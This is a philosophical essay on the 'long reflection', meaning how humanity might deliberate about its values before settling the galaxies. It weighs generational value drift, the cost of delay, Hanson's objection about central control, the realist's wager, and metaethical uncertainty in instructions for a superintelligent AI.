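If the reflection lasted for centuries, the people whose values it began with would die and later generations would take their place. Stocker counts 500 generations in 10,000 years and asks why they would all make sacrifices for people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the Pyramids. Even if later generations were willing to make those sacrifices, they might not share the first generation's values.

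Suppose people initially give preventing suffering an average weight of 0.9, and each generation moves 1 per cent of the way from its parents' view towards 0.5. The first generation's children would average 0.896, a change nobody would notice. After 500 generations the average would be about 0.503, and over 99 per cent of the original difference from 0.5 would have disappeared.

If realism is true and T is 0.5, the reflection has succeeded, because it has almost completely corrected a mistake. It makes no difference that the people who began it are dead. Replacing them may have helped, because young people are often less attached to old errors. A realist should worry only if something other than the truth is causing the change. If T were 0.9, the same change over 500 generations would have turned a correct view into a false one.

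If idealising subjectivism is true, what is valuable for the first generation depends partly on the values they started with. Their descendants can be right about what is valuable for themselves and still build a future that the first generation would have disliked however long they had reflected. Whether the first generation has lost anything depends on what they wanted. Those who wanted their descendants to make up their own minds, as parents often want for their children, would have got their wish. But someone who mainly wanted to prevent suffering would have lost out if the descendants who came to control the galaxies cared much less about preventing it.

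On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked MacAskill whether a long reflection might be dangerous. Patel's worry was that if past moral progress was a random walk and humanity has been lucky, another thousand years could undo it. MacAskill answered that moral progress isn't a random walk in general, because many forces shape what people believe, including their reasoning about what is right. A realist can hope that this reasoning brings each generation closer to T. A subjectivist can agree that moral arguments influence people, but she still needs a reason for the founders to welcome where those arguments lead their descendants.

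Bentham's Bulldog uses the same problem to support handing decisions to reflective AI systems. The blogger compares keeping today's values for millions of years to letting the ancient Egyptians impose theirs on everyone who came after them. Without such a lock-in, the values that spread best will tend to last, and they may be neither right nor recognisably human. The blogger concludes that strange values are not a special disadvantage of handing decisions to AI. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that human control would preserve human values, but it doesn't show that every change is equally bad. Marta could welcome a change that came from better information and object to one that happened because people who cared less about suffering had more children.

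The founders could protect themselves without locking anything in. AI systems could estimate at the start what each founder would value after reflection, and later generations could give these estimates a share of the votes. Or the founders could live long enough to finish the reflection themselves, though Stocker notes that radically longer lives are one of the things people would need to reflect on first.

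A shorter reflection would also solve the problem, but if Torges is right, people can't change their values properly in a few weeks. If the reflection lasts for centuries, the people who finish it won't be the ones who started it. Subjectivists therefore face a conflict that realists mostly avoid. With ordinary lifespans, a subjectivist who accepts both points has reason to prefer a reflection of a few decades, which is long enough for someone to live through a change in her values and short enough for her to see the result.

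### What waiting would cost

The universe is expanding, so every year some galaxies move permanently out of reach. Ord estimates the loss at about one part in five billion per year of delay, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure. Something leaving today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies now up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and that distance shrinks by one light year with each year of waiting. The reachable volume is proportional to the cube of the distance, so the share lost each year is about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion.

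About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so Ord's figure amounts to four galaxies a year. The table compares this with the risk that humanity dies out while it waits. It assumes that this risk is one in a million per year, about Ord's estimate for natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and that people could have escaped it by settling other star systems.

| Length of reflection | Galaxies lost | Share of reachable galaxies | Chance of extinction while waiting |
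|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | A third of one | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 12 million |
| 100 years | 400 | 1 in 50 million | 0.01% |
| 10,000 years | 40,000 | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 1 million years | 4 million | 0.02% | 63% |

The forty thousand lost galaxies are a tiny fraction of those that would remain. Over 10,000 years, the expected loss from extinction risk is about 5,000 times as large as the loss of those galaxies. This is why MacAskill and Ord wanted to make humanity safe before it started to reflect. If even a small risk remains, a long reflection could do more harm by prolonging humanity's exposure to it than by letting galaxies move out of reach.

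At the lower end of MacAskill's estimate, the future can be expected to achieve 5 per cent of its possible value. By the same calculation, a reflection of 10,000 years is worthwhile if it raises this to just over 5.05 per cent, while a reflection of a million years would have to raise it to nearly 14 per cent. On these assumptions, the shorter period is easy to justify, but the longer one is hard to justify unless the extra 990,000 years would add a great deal.

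These sums treat value as proportional to the number of galaxies and use the same scale for everyone. That suits a realist who thinks T has this form. For a subjectivist, the loss from waiting depends on who is waiting. Homesteaders, who care only about the Milky Way, would lose nothing as the distant galaxies receded. But someone who wanted to see other worlds with her own children would lose what she hoped for if the reflection outlasted them. Stocker quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who objected to treating living people as columns that hold up a floor for others to dance on. A realist may answer that the interests of future people outweigh those of living people. A subjectivist who wants people's cooperation needs to give them something they want during their own lives, and a reflection that allowed prosperity, medicine and local experiments would give them a lot.

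### Central control and choices that cannot wait

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that a reflection lasting from centuries to a million years, as some have proposed, would require a dangerous amount of government (*‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, 2021). The excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* give his reasons. Many small, local choices are correlated, and within a few decades they add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. For example, the world's cities were rearranged around cars because millions of people bought them, without anyone deciding on the overall result. Since irreversible change is so common, preventing it for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic.

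Defenders of the long reflection can reply that they never wanted to prevent all irreversible change. A ban on settling other star systems would require someone to watch for launches, but it could leave people free to buy cars, so it would involve much less control. But values also change through many small choices. A realist can let culture drift as long as people remain able to find the truth. A subjectivist who wanted to keep the founders' values in place for centuries, however, would have to control what parents taught their children, and Hanson's argument gives anyone reason to fear that kind of intrusion.

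Stocker argues that even the smaller amount of control would decide too much in advance. To remove the risk of nuclear war, humanity might need a world government or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. People would then be likely to defend the society they had built. If that society had created and destroyed trillions of conscious AI systems along the way, its philosophers might find reasons why those systems didn't matter, much as Aristotle found reasons to justify slavery.

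Stocker also expects somebody to break the agreement. The first group to settle the galaxy might gain so much that waiting would be irrational from its own point of view, and each group would know that the others had the same temptation. If a hundred groups were able to launch, and each had a one in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year, the chance that all of them would wait for ten years is 99 per cent, but the chance that they would all wait for 10,000 years is about one in 22,000. A long reflection would therefore need a government able to stop every group, and Stocker thinks such a government would have to be authoritarian.

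Such a government might also produce poor philosophy. Thucydides wanted to write a history that would last for all time, but Stocker doubts that he could have written it without living through the Peloponnesian War. Moral philosophy may also depend on the pressures and conflicts of real societies, and a world that suppressed them for 10,000 years could stagnate. This objection is stronger for realists like Railton, who think people learn about morality from the results of different ways of living, than for those who expect to find moral truths by argument alone. Letting small communities live differently would partly address it.

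Stocker thinks the best reply to his objections is to make the reflection much shorter. By one estimate, all the human minds that have ever existed performed about 10³⁶ computations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² every second, enough to repeat the whole history of human thought a million times a second. He isn't persuaded, because people would make many irreversible decisions while building the computer. The figures also don't show that moral philosophy is only a matter of computation. A subjectivist would still have to decide whose thoughts the machine should continue, and how.

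Some choices can't wait for a long reflection. People developing powerful AI have to give it some aims, and a country facing a threat may have only days to respond. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests starting with a pause short enough to be realistic. The country that leads in AI could stop frontier development for a month and decide during that time whether it needed another. Or it could invite every country to a one-month convention to write a constitution covering matters such as space resources and the rights of AI systems. The delegates could agree on a temporary constitution for a year and then negotiate again. The whole process might take thousands of years if people did all the reflection themselves, or months if they deferred to AI advisers.

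Extending the pause in stages is a good answer to the demand that humanity commit in advance to 10,000 years. Each extension would also rest on better information than anyone has now. A realist could extend the pause whenever the expected gain in knowledge was worth the delay. A subjectivist would need to be more careful, because each period would change the people who decide whether to continue.

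A series of extensions can also keep a bad government in power. Forethought describes leaders who secure their position for ten years, then use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. If they kept doubling, ten terms would last 10,230 years in total, slightly longer than MacAskill's original reflection. MacAskill told Wiblin that any single actor would probably have the wrong moral view even after reflecting, and that people with total power are less likely to reflect well because nobody argues with them as an equal. A subjectivist can object to living under a ruler's values without calling them wrong. Whether or not moral realism is true, the people who govern during a pause should not decide whether to extend it.

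## Choosing a process while unsure which view of morality is true

Whoever designs a reflection has to choose its form without knowing whether there are moral truths, and philosophers disagree about whether there are. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62 per cent of the 1,719 academic philosophers who answered the question in 2020 accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 26 per cent towards anti-realism, and about 13 per cent gave another answer.

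On a more detailed question, 32 per cent of the 1,024 respondents favoured naturalist realism, 27 per cent non-naturalism, 21 per cent constructivism, 11 per cent expressivism and 5 per cent error theory. The last three add up to more than the 26 per cent who favoured anti-realism on the simpler question. The two groups of respondents were not identical, but some constructivists probably don't think of themselves as anti-realists.

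These shares are not probabilities. In *The despair of normative realism bot*, Carlsmith wonders whether people who already think the subject matter of ethics is real are more likely to make a career of it, just as philosophers of religion are reportedly unusually likely to believe in God. This is less of a worry here because the survey included philosophers of every speciality. Still, someone with no strong opinion would be rash to treat either view as too unlikely to plan for.

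### Whether the case for reflection depends on realism

*For A Deep Reflection* argues, by comparison with beauty, that the case for reflection doesn't depend on realism. Philosophers are even more divided about beauty than about morality. In the same survey, 44 per cent favoured the view that aesthetic value is objective and 41 per cent that it is subjective.

Suppose a town wants to turn empty land into the most beautiful park it can. It should think before digging. If beauty is objective, the town could find the best judge of landscapes in the country and build what she recommends, even if the residents dislike the plans. If beauty depends on each person's taste, the town should show the residents several parks and find out what they come to enjoy, and it might end up building three small gardens. The comparison with beauty therefore supports careful thought, but it doesn't settle whom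 to ask or what to do when people disagree. It also gives no reason to prefer a long collective debate to computed extrapolation or delegation.

*For A Deep Reflection* also argues that anyone who doubts that more reflection would improve large decisions should probably favour less reflection than people do now, because the present amount is unlikely to be exactly right. This argument is useful against people who defend the status quo out of habit. But the value of more reflection may depend on its kind. One reader of the essay objects that any step in an argument may be mistaken, so people who reason for a long time without testing their ideas against experience are likely to go badly wrong. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, a chain of a hundred steps has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no mistake.

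This danger is greatest for non-naturalist realists, who have little to test their moral ideas against except other intuitions. The reader's solution is to settle space and reflect at the same time, which would provide plenty of experience but could make some mistakes permanent.

### Betting on realism

Some philosophers think they can ignore the possibility that realism is false. If nothing matters unless there are moral truths, they argue, then a person loses nothing that matters by acting as if moral truths exist. Carlsmith calls this the realist's wager, and it resembles Pascal's argument for believing in God. Some people who accept the wager think realism is quite unlikely.

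The wager could change which process humanity chooses. Suppose a truth-seeking process would follow its inquiry's conclusions about what is morally true, even if hardly anyone came to want the result. A consent-based process would do only what people accepted after reflecting. The table scores each process out of 100 on how good its results would be if realism is true, and on how much of what people care about it would achieve if realism is false. It assumes a 10 per cent chance that realism is true.

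| Process | Score if realism is true | Score if realism is false | Expected score on the wager | Expected score if both cases count fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-seeking | 100 | 5 | 10 | 14.5 |
| Consent-based | 60 | 90 | 6 | 87 |

Under the wager, everything in the third column counts as zero, so the truth-seeking process comes out ahead. If the anti-realist case instead counts for a fraction *w* of the realist case, the truth-seeking process scores 10 + 4.5*w* and the consent-based process scores 6 + 81*w*. The consent-based process is then better if *w* is more than about 0.05. For someone who gives realism a 62 per cent chance, the same as its share in the survey, the consent-based process is better only if *w* is more than about 0.77. So how much things matter without moral truths can decide the choice even for people who think realism is probably true.

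Carlsmith tests the wager by imagining an angel who knows the truth about metaethics and offers a deal. If non-naturalist realism is true, you get a hundred dollars. If it is false, the angel burns you, your family and a hundred children alive. By the wager's reasoning, someone who is 99 per cent sure nothing matters, and gives the remaining 1 per cent to non-naturalist realism, should value the deal at one dollar and accept it. Carlsmith would refuse, and he suspects that many people who endorse the wager in a seminar would refuse too.

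He gives two explanations for refusing. One is that the gambler should have been less certain that nothing matters in a purely natural world. Joy, pain and love would still exist in such a world, and it would be overconfident to give no chance to the view that they are enough for something to matter. The other applies even if someone is sure that the only alternative to realism is nihilism, the view that there are no facts about what matters. Nihilism, like error theory, doesn't imply that anyone should be indifferent, and most people would still care whether children burned.

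Carlsmith imagines a court that decides whether to take a deal under which the burning happens only if nihilism is true. The judge asks representatives of the different views whether people *should* take it. The nihilist has to reply that there are no "shoulds" in her world, so the judge ignores her, even though she desperately wants the court to refuse. Carlsmith thinks the judge could just as well have asked what each representative wanted.

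A commenter on Carlsmith's essay replies that a nihilist's wants give her no reason to act. If she sees a deer caught in barbed wire and wants it to go free, then on her own view she has no more reason to untangle the wire than to go home and read *Hamlet*. That is correct, but she can free the deer because she wants to, without first establishing that she has a reason. A defender of the wager has to assume that only reasons should influence a decision under uncertainty, and the nihilist need not accept this.

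A more modest wager is easier to defend. In *A Normativity Wager for Skeptics*, O'Neill (2023) considers a sceptic who suspends judgement about whether there are any reasons for action. O'Neill concludes that the usual wagers would not directly end the sceptic's doubt, but that a different one would motivate her to try to act on whatever reasons she might have. Applied to a long reflection, this supports spending some effort on searching for moral truths in case they exist, but not a policy that would sacrifice what people care about whenever there are no such truths.

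Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* also defends a limited wager, on naturalist realism. Gloor compares moral views to mountains that a traveller is trying to see through fog. If the fog clears to reveal only one mountain, realism is true. If there are several, anti-realism is true, and she may climb one of them or feel unable to choose. If she can't choose, she loses nothing by looking again in case the mountains are parts of a single larger one, but if she has already committed to a mountain, looking again would mean giving up something she cares about.

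Gloor argues that her loss would be as bad as missing the moral truth, because her conviction is the same whether or not everyone else would come to share it. His argument depends on treating realism as the view that careful people would agree about morality. A realist who thinks moral truths could hold even if everybody rejected them will not accept that the two losses are equally bad.

### How much more things could matter if realism is true

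A supporter of the wager might grant that things matter somewhat if realism is false, but insist that they matter much more if it is true. Carlsmith measures this with two buttons. A red button saves one life if non-naturalist realism is true, and a blue button saves *N* lives if it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that non-naturalist realism is true, a 1 per cent chance that things matter in a purely natural world, and an 89 per cent chance that nothing matters. If she counts only lives that matter, she should be indifferent between the buttons when *N* is 10.

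If she also thinks that each life matters ten times as much under non-naturalist realism, *N* rises to 100. She would then prefer a 10 per cent chance of saving one life to a 90 per cent chance of saving 99. Carlsmith's *N* is less than 1, since he thinks this kind of realism is probably false and would care about the people whether or not it is true.

Nobody has a good way to choose the multiplier. If a person would accept the same moral theory whether or not realism is true, Carlsmith thinks the natural choice is to treat a life as mattering equally in both cases. But many people's moral views depend on their metaethics. For example, someone might accept the total view of population ethics if realism is true, but otherwise care only about people who already exist. They couldn't use the creation of a happy person as a common unit, because it would be valuable in one case and worth nothing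 in the other. Multipliers are also hard to limit. If objective moral facts deserve extra weight, the commands of a god might deserve even more, and those of a god who claimed to matter a trillion times as much as any other would deserve still more.

Averaging over several multipliers creates a further problem, because the result depends on the choice of unit. Suppose Marta thinks that a life is equally likely to matter ten times as much under realism as under anti-realism, or only a tenth as much. If her unit is the value of a life under anti-realism, the average value of a life under realism is (10 + 0.1) ÷ 2, or 5.05. If her unit is instead the value of a life under realism, the average value under anti-realism is also 5.05. Whichever view she doesn't use to set the unit seems about five times as important as the other.

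These problems can have practical consequences. Carlsmith mentions that a version of the realist's wager once led Yudkowsky to want to bring about the singularity, the arrival of superhuman intelligence, as fast as possible. Yudkowsky later thought this had been a serious mistake.

### Gloor's argument that moral uncertainty implies doubt about realism

A confident realist might say that she doesn't need a wager. In *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, Gloor argues that few people who want more moral reflection are entitled to this confidence. His argument has roughly four premises:

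1. A confident moral realist, in the sense that matters here, believes that moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinions and that they settle disputed questions, such as those in population ethics.
2. Someone who is morally uncertain about these questions has only a vague idea of what the truths are.
3. Someone with only a vague idea of them can't be confident that they exist, unless she has some other good evidence.
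4. Nobody has good enough evidence of another kind.

So people who are morally uncertain should also be uncertain about realism, or else reject it.

The first premise uses a narrower definition of realism than most philosophers do. Someone who thinks it is objectively wrong to torture children, but has no idea whether World A is better than World B, is a realist in the ordinary sense. Gloor is willing to call her view realism, specifically "minimalist moral realism," but points out that the wrongness of torturing children is no evidence that the question about A and B has an answer. This seems right, and a long reflection would mostly deal with questions like the one about A and B.

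Realists can object to the third premise by arguing that people are often sure something exists before they can see it clearly. In Gloor's example, someone who glimpses a large grey shape behind some bushes can be confident that it is an animal without knowing whether it is an elephant, a rhino or a hippo. He replies, as he does to comparisons with mathematics and chemistry, that moral philosophers have no agreed methods.

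A stronger reply is that a person doesn't need even a glimpse. Everyone can be sure that the number of grains of sand on a beach is either odd or even, although nobody will ever know which. A realist with a general argument that moral claims are true or false, such as Williamson's, may be equally sure that there is a truth about A and B. But people are confident about the sand because they know what it would be to count it. Also, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" might both be false without the two worlds being equally good, a possibility that has no equivalent for the sand. An argument that moral claims are true or false would not rule this out.

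Gloor goes too far when he adds that the idea of moral facts nobody could ever discover is unintelligible. What a particular dinosaur ate on a particular day is an ordinary fact, even though nobody can find it out. His main conclusion doesn't depend on this claim. People usually want a long reflection because they are unsure about questions like A and B, and that uncertainty also gives them some reason to avoid a process that would work only if realism is true.

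### Instructions that depend on whether there are moral truths

Designers could instead write an instruction that covers both possibilities. In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers telling a superintelligent AI system to do whatever is morally right and relying on its intelligence to work out what that is. If there is no such thing as moral rightness, the system could fall back on CEV and act on the wishes people would share after reflection.

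This proposal is attractive because its designers don't have to decide whether realism is true. If realism *is* true, the main drawback is that doing the right thing might require humanity to give up nearly everything it cares about. Bostrom therefore also considers a milder instruction, under which the system would rule out anything morally impermissible and let CEV choose among the remaining options. How much this helps depends on what morality permits. CEV would have many options if people may do anything that doesn't violate someone's rights, but almost none if they must always do what is best.

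The system would still have to find out whether there are moral truths, and people disagree about how to do that. Suppose the designers tell it to pursue moral rightness if realism is more likely than not. They would first have to define realism. If the system relied on philosophers' opinions, realism would pass the test with 62 per cent support in the survey, counting every kind. Non-naturalism alone, which many realists think is the only kind worth wanting, would fail with 27 per cent.

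The designers might ask the system to look for evidence instead. It could simulate many groups of careful reflectors and see whether they agreed. Suppose the system starts by giving realism a 62 per cent chance, and the groups disagree. The result depends on how likely the groups were to agree in the first place:

| Chance of agreement if realism is true | Chance of agreement if realism is false | Confidence in realism after disagreement | What the system does |
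|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 45% | Follows CEV |
| 60% | 50% | 57% | Tries to do what is morally right |

The two rows differ only in the probability that people would agree if there were no moral truths. They might agree because they share a human psychology. Philosophers also disagree about this probability, and the system's estimate of it could determine what happens to every galaxy within reach.

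The system could lower the stakes by dividing resources instead of switching between instructions. With 62 per cent confidence in realism, it might use 62 per cent of the galaxies for whatever it judged to be morally best and leave the rest to people's reflected wishes. A small change in its confidence would then move only a small share of the galaxies. This makes complete failure less likely, but it makes some loss almost certain. If realism is false, most of the galaxies would serve a purpose that perhaps nobody wanted, and if it is true, people might use their share for something terrible.

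### Idealising subjectivism as an interim view

People might look instead for a single rule that does fairly well whichever view is correct. Carlsmith once thought idealising subjectivism could serve as an interim view of this kind. If there are moral truths that careful reflectors always come to accept, a person who follows her idealised values will follow those truths. If there are moral truths that even ideal reflectors could miss, her idealised values would still be her best attempt at finding them. And if there are no truths beyond what idealised people value, she will be right by definition. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor similarly describes deferring to one's idealised values as robust under metaethical uncertainty, but he warns against deferring too much and thinks no single degree of deference is right for everyone.

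The interim view gives people a good reason to reflect but less guidance on how to do it. If there are moral truths that Marta could miss, her own idealised values may not be her best guide to them, because somebody else might be a more reliable judge. She may also have to choose between procedures that suit different views. Suppose her attachment to her family biases her judgement about strangers, and one procedure would weaken that attachment while another would leave it alone. A realist might recommend the first as more accurate. A subjectivist's recommendation would depend on whether Marta regards the attachment as a bias or as one of the things she values most.

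Carlsmith has since become more doubtful about the interim view. He came to think that metaethical questions affect moral ones in too many ways for people to remain neutral, and that "follow your idealisation procedure" is not a well-defined instruction. He also noticed that a similar argument could make either kind of realism the interim view, since a person would do the same reflection anyway.

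### Dai's six possibilities

Dividing views only into realism and anti-realism leaves out some differences that matter for designing the process. In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Wei Dai lists six views and says he can't rule any of them out. He would call them, in order, realist and internalist, realist and externalist, relativist, subjectivist, moral anti-realist, and normative anti-realist. The short names in the table describe what each view implies about reflection, and the last three columns show what that view would require.

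| View | What reflection aims at | Whose starting values matter | Whether it needs a long collective process |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared moral facts*: there are facts about what to prefer, and most advanced species discover and follow them. | The facts | Nobody's, except as evidence | Only if it finds the facts more reliably than a few good inquirers would |
| *Mixed motives*: there are facts about what everyone should value, but they control only part of most minds. | The facts, and a compromise with people's other wishes | Everyone's, for the part that isn't moral | Not for the inquiry, but people need to negotiate the compromise |
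| *A correct method*: there are no values that everyone should have, but there is a right way to turn feelings and vague intuitions into preferences. | The method, and then what it gives for each person | Each person's own | A few people could find the method, and everyone could then use it |
| *Stable reflection*: there is no correct method, but each person's reflection leads to one settled set of values. | Each person's settled values | Each person's own | People could reflect separately and then negotiate |
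| *Unstable reflection*: where a person ends up depends on accidents, such as whether she drank coffee before she began. | No single endpoint, so people have to choose | Each person's own, as they happen to be | More time may only produce different answers |
| *No normative facts*: there are no facts even about what is rational. | Whatever people decide to aim at | Whoever's people decide to count | No fact requires one or rules one out |

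A reader asked Dai how a correct method differs from stable reflection, since both give each person her own values. He answered that if there is a correct method, someone could reflect until her views stopped changing and still have reflected wrongly. For example, at least one of Marta's two endpoints, 0.8 and 0.6, is a mistake if there is a correct method, but neither is a mistake if her reflection is simply unstable.

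None of the six views makes a long collective process necessary for finding out what is valuable. If there are shared moral facts, such a process might be the most reliable method, depending on how good the alternatives are. On most of the other views, reflecting collectively is useful mainly because people share a universe and have to agree on what to do with it. Dai deliberately leaves cooperation and compromise out of his list, so the last column goes beyond his question.

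This also helps explain why Yudkowsky proposed extrapolation instead of a search for universal moral truths. Dai thinks Yudkowsky's view is closest to the correct-method view, or perhaps to the stable-reflection view. One commenter doubts that the stable-reflection view fits with CEV, because without a correct method there is less reason to expect different people's values to agree.

### Features that suit most of the views

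Carlsmith thinks some goals make sense under many metaethical views. His main example is to "make it to a wise and empowered future", where people can understand these questions much better. Three more specific features also do well under most of the views on Dai's list.

**Avoiding lock-in.** If there are shared moral facts, an early lock-in could make a moral mistake permanent. If there is a correct method of reflection, or if people's reflection is stable, early lock-in could fix their values before they know what they really want. Unstable reflection is the hardest case, because someone who knows that her values would change for arbitrary reasons may prefer to lock in her current ones. But other people have the same motive, and most of them can't expect to succeed. An agreement not to lock in anyone's values would protect them all, though it won't appeal to someone powerful enough to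 impose her own.

**Better factual knowledge**, such as knowledge about consciousness, physics and the effects of different institutions, would be useful on every view in the table. Someone who wants to free a deer caught in wire has to understand how the wire is holding it, whether or not there are any normative facts. The exceptions are facts or experiences that would change a person's values in ways she would reject beforehand. On a realist view she might be wrong to avoid them, but if reflection is unstable, she may have good reason to.

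Realists and subjectivists both have reasons to preserve varied moral views. A realist wants independent groups because they can expose one another's mistakes and because agreement between them is better evidence. A subjectivist wants to preserve different views because they are part of what she is trying to satisfy. If reflection is unstable, variety also prevents one accident from deciding everybody's values. The reasons differ most at the end of the process. If people discovered shared moral facts, a realist might see no point in preserving the views that turned out to be false, while a subjectivist would have had no reason to call those views false in the first place.

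These three features rule out some bad processes but leave several options. A long reflection could have all three, but so could a series of short pauses, or a federation of communities that kept experimenting without a separate period of reflection. An AI system that extrapolated people's values could also have them if its first decisions were reversible.

### Where the views conflict

Suppose that after fifty years of reflection, most people have lost any special attachment to their families and care equally about all conscious beings. If there are shared moral facts, this change could reflect a major moral discovery. On the mixed-motives view, people's moral motives may have come to determine decisions that their other motives should also have influenced. If reflection is unstable, reading different books might have left everyone more devoted to their families than before.

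The designers could limit the damage by letting volunteers change first while everyone else kept their share of control. The volunteers could then try to explain what they had learned. This arrangement suits most anti-realists and gives realists some evidence. But if people have to lose the attachment before they can see that the change is right, those who kept it would never be convinced and could block a correct conclusion forever.

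**Overriding dissenters.** If 95 per cent of people end up wanting to fill the universe with worlds like World B, and 5 per cent think this would be dreadful, then on a realist view one group is probably mistaken, and it could be the majority. If the majority is right and value is proportional to the number of galaxies, leaving 5 per cent of the galaxies to the dissenters would lose about 5 per cent of the possible value. If subjectivism is true and the majority takes every galaxy, the dissenters may lose everything they hoped for. A designer who takes both views seriously should therefore usually give the dissenters their share.

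This reasoning fails if the dissenters want to do something terrible with their share. Suppose that each good galaxy counts as +1 and each galaxy full of suffering as −10. If the dissenters filled five of every hundred galaxies with suffering and the other ninety-five were good, the total would be 45 instead of 100. Any sensible division needs limits on what people may do with their share. To set those limits, the designers would have to make moral judgements before the reflection was complete, and they could not expect every dissenter to agree.

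If there are shared moral facts, people should keep reflecting until further inquiry is no longer worth the delay. If there are none but each person's reflection is stable, she can stop when her views settle, which may take some people a year and others a century. If reflection is unstable, more of it may only replace one arbitrary answer with another, and people who already have firm convictions could lose them without gaining anything.

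Part of this conflict disappears if individuals can stop at different times. Someone who was satisfied with her conclusions could record them and keep her share of the final decision while others went on reflecting. But a decision about distant galaxies needs a common date. People who had finished would want an early date, while those still hoping to discover a moral truth would want a later one. Everyone could agree on a date at the beginning, before knowing which group they would be in, and require broad support to extend it. That seems fair, although a realist who believed she was close to an answer when the date arrived would have good reason to regret agreeing to it.
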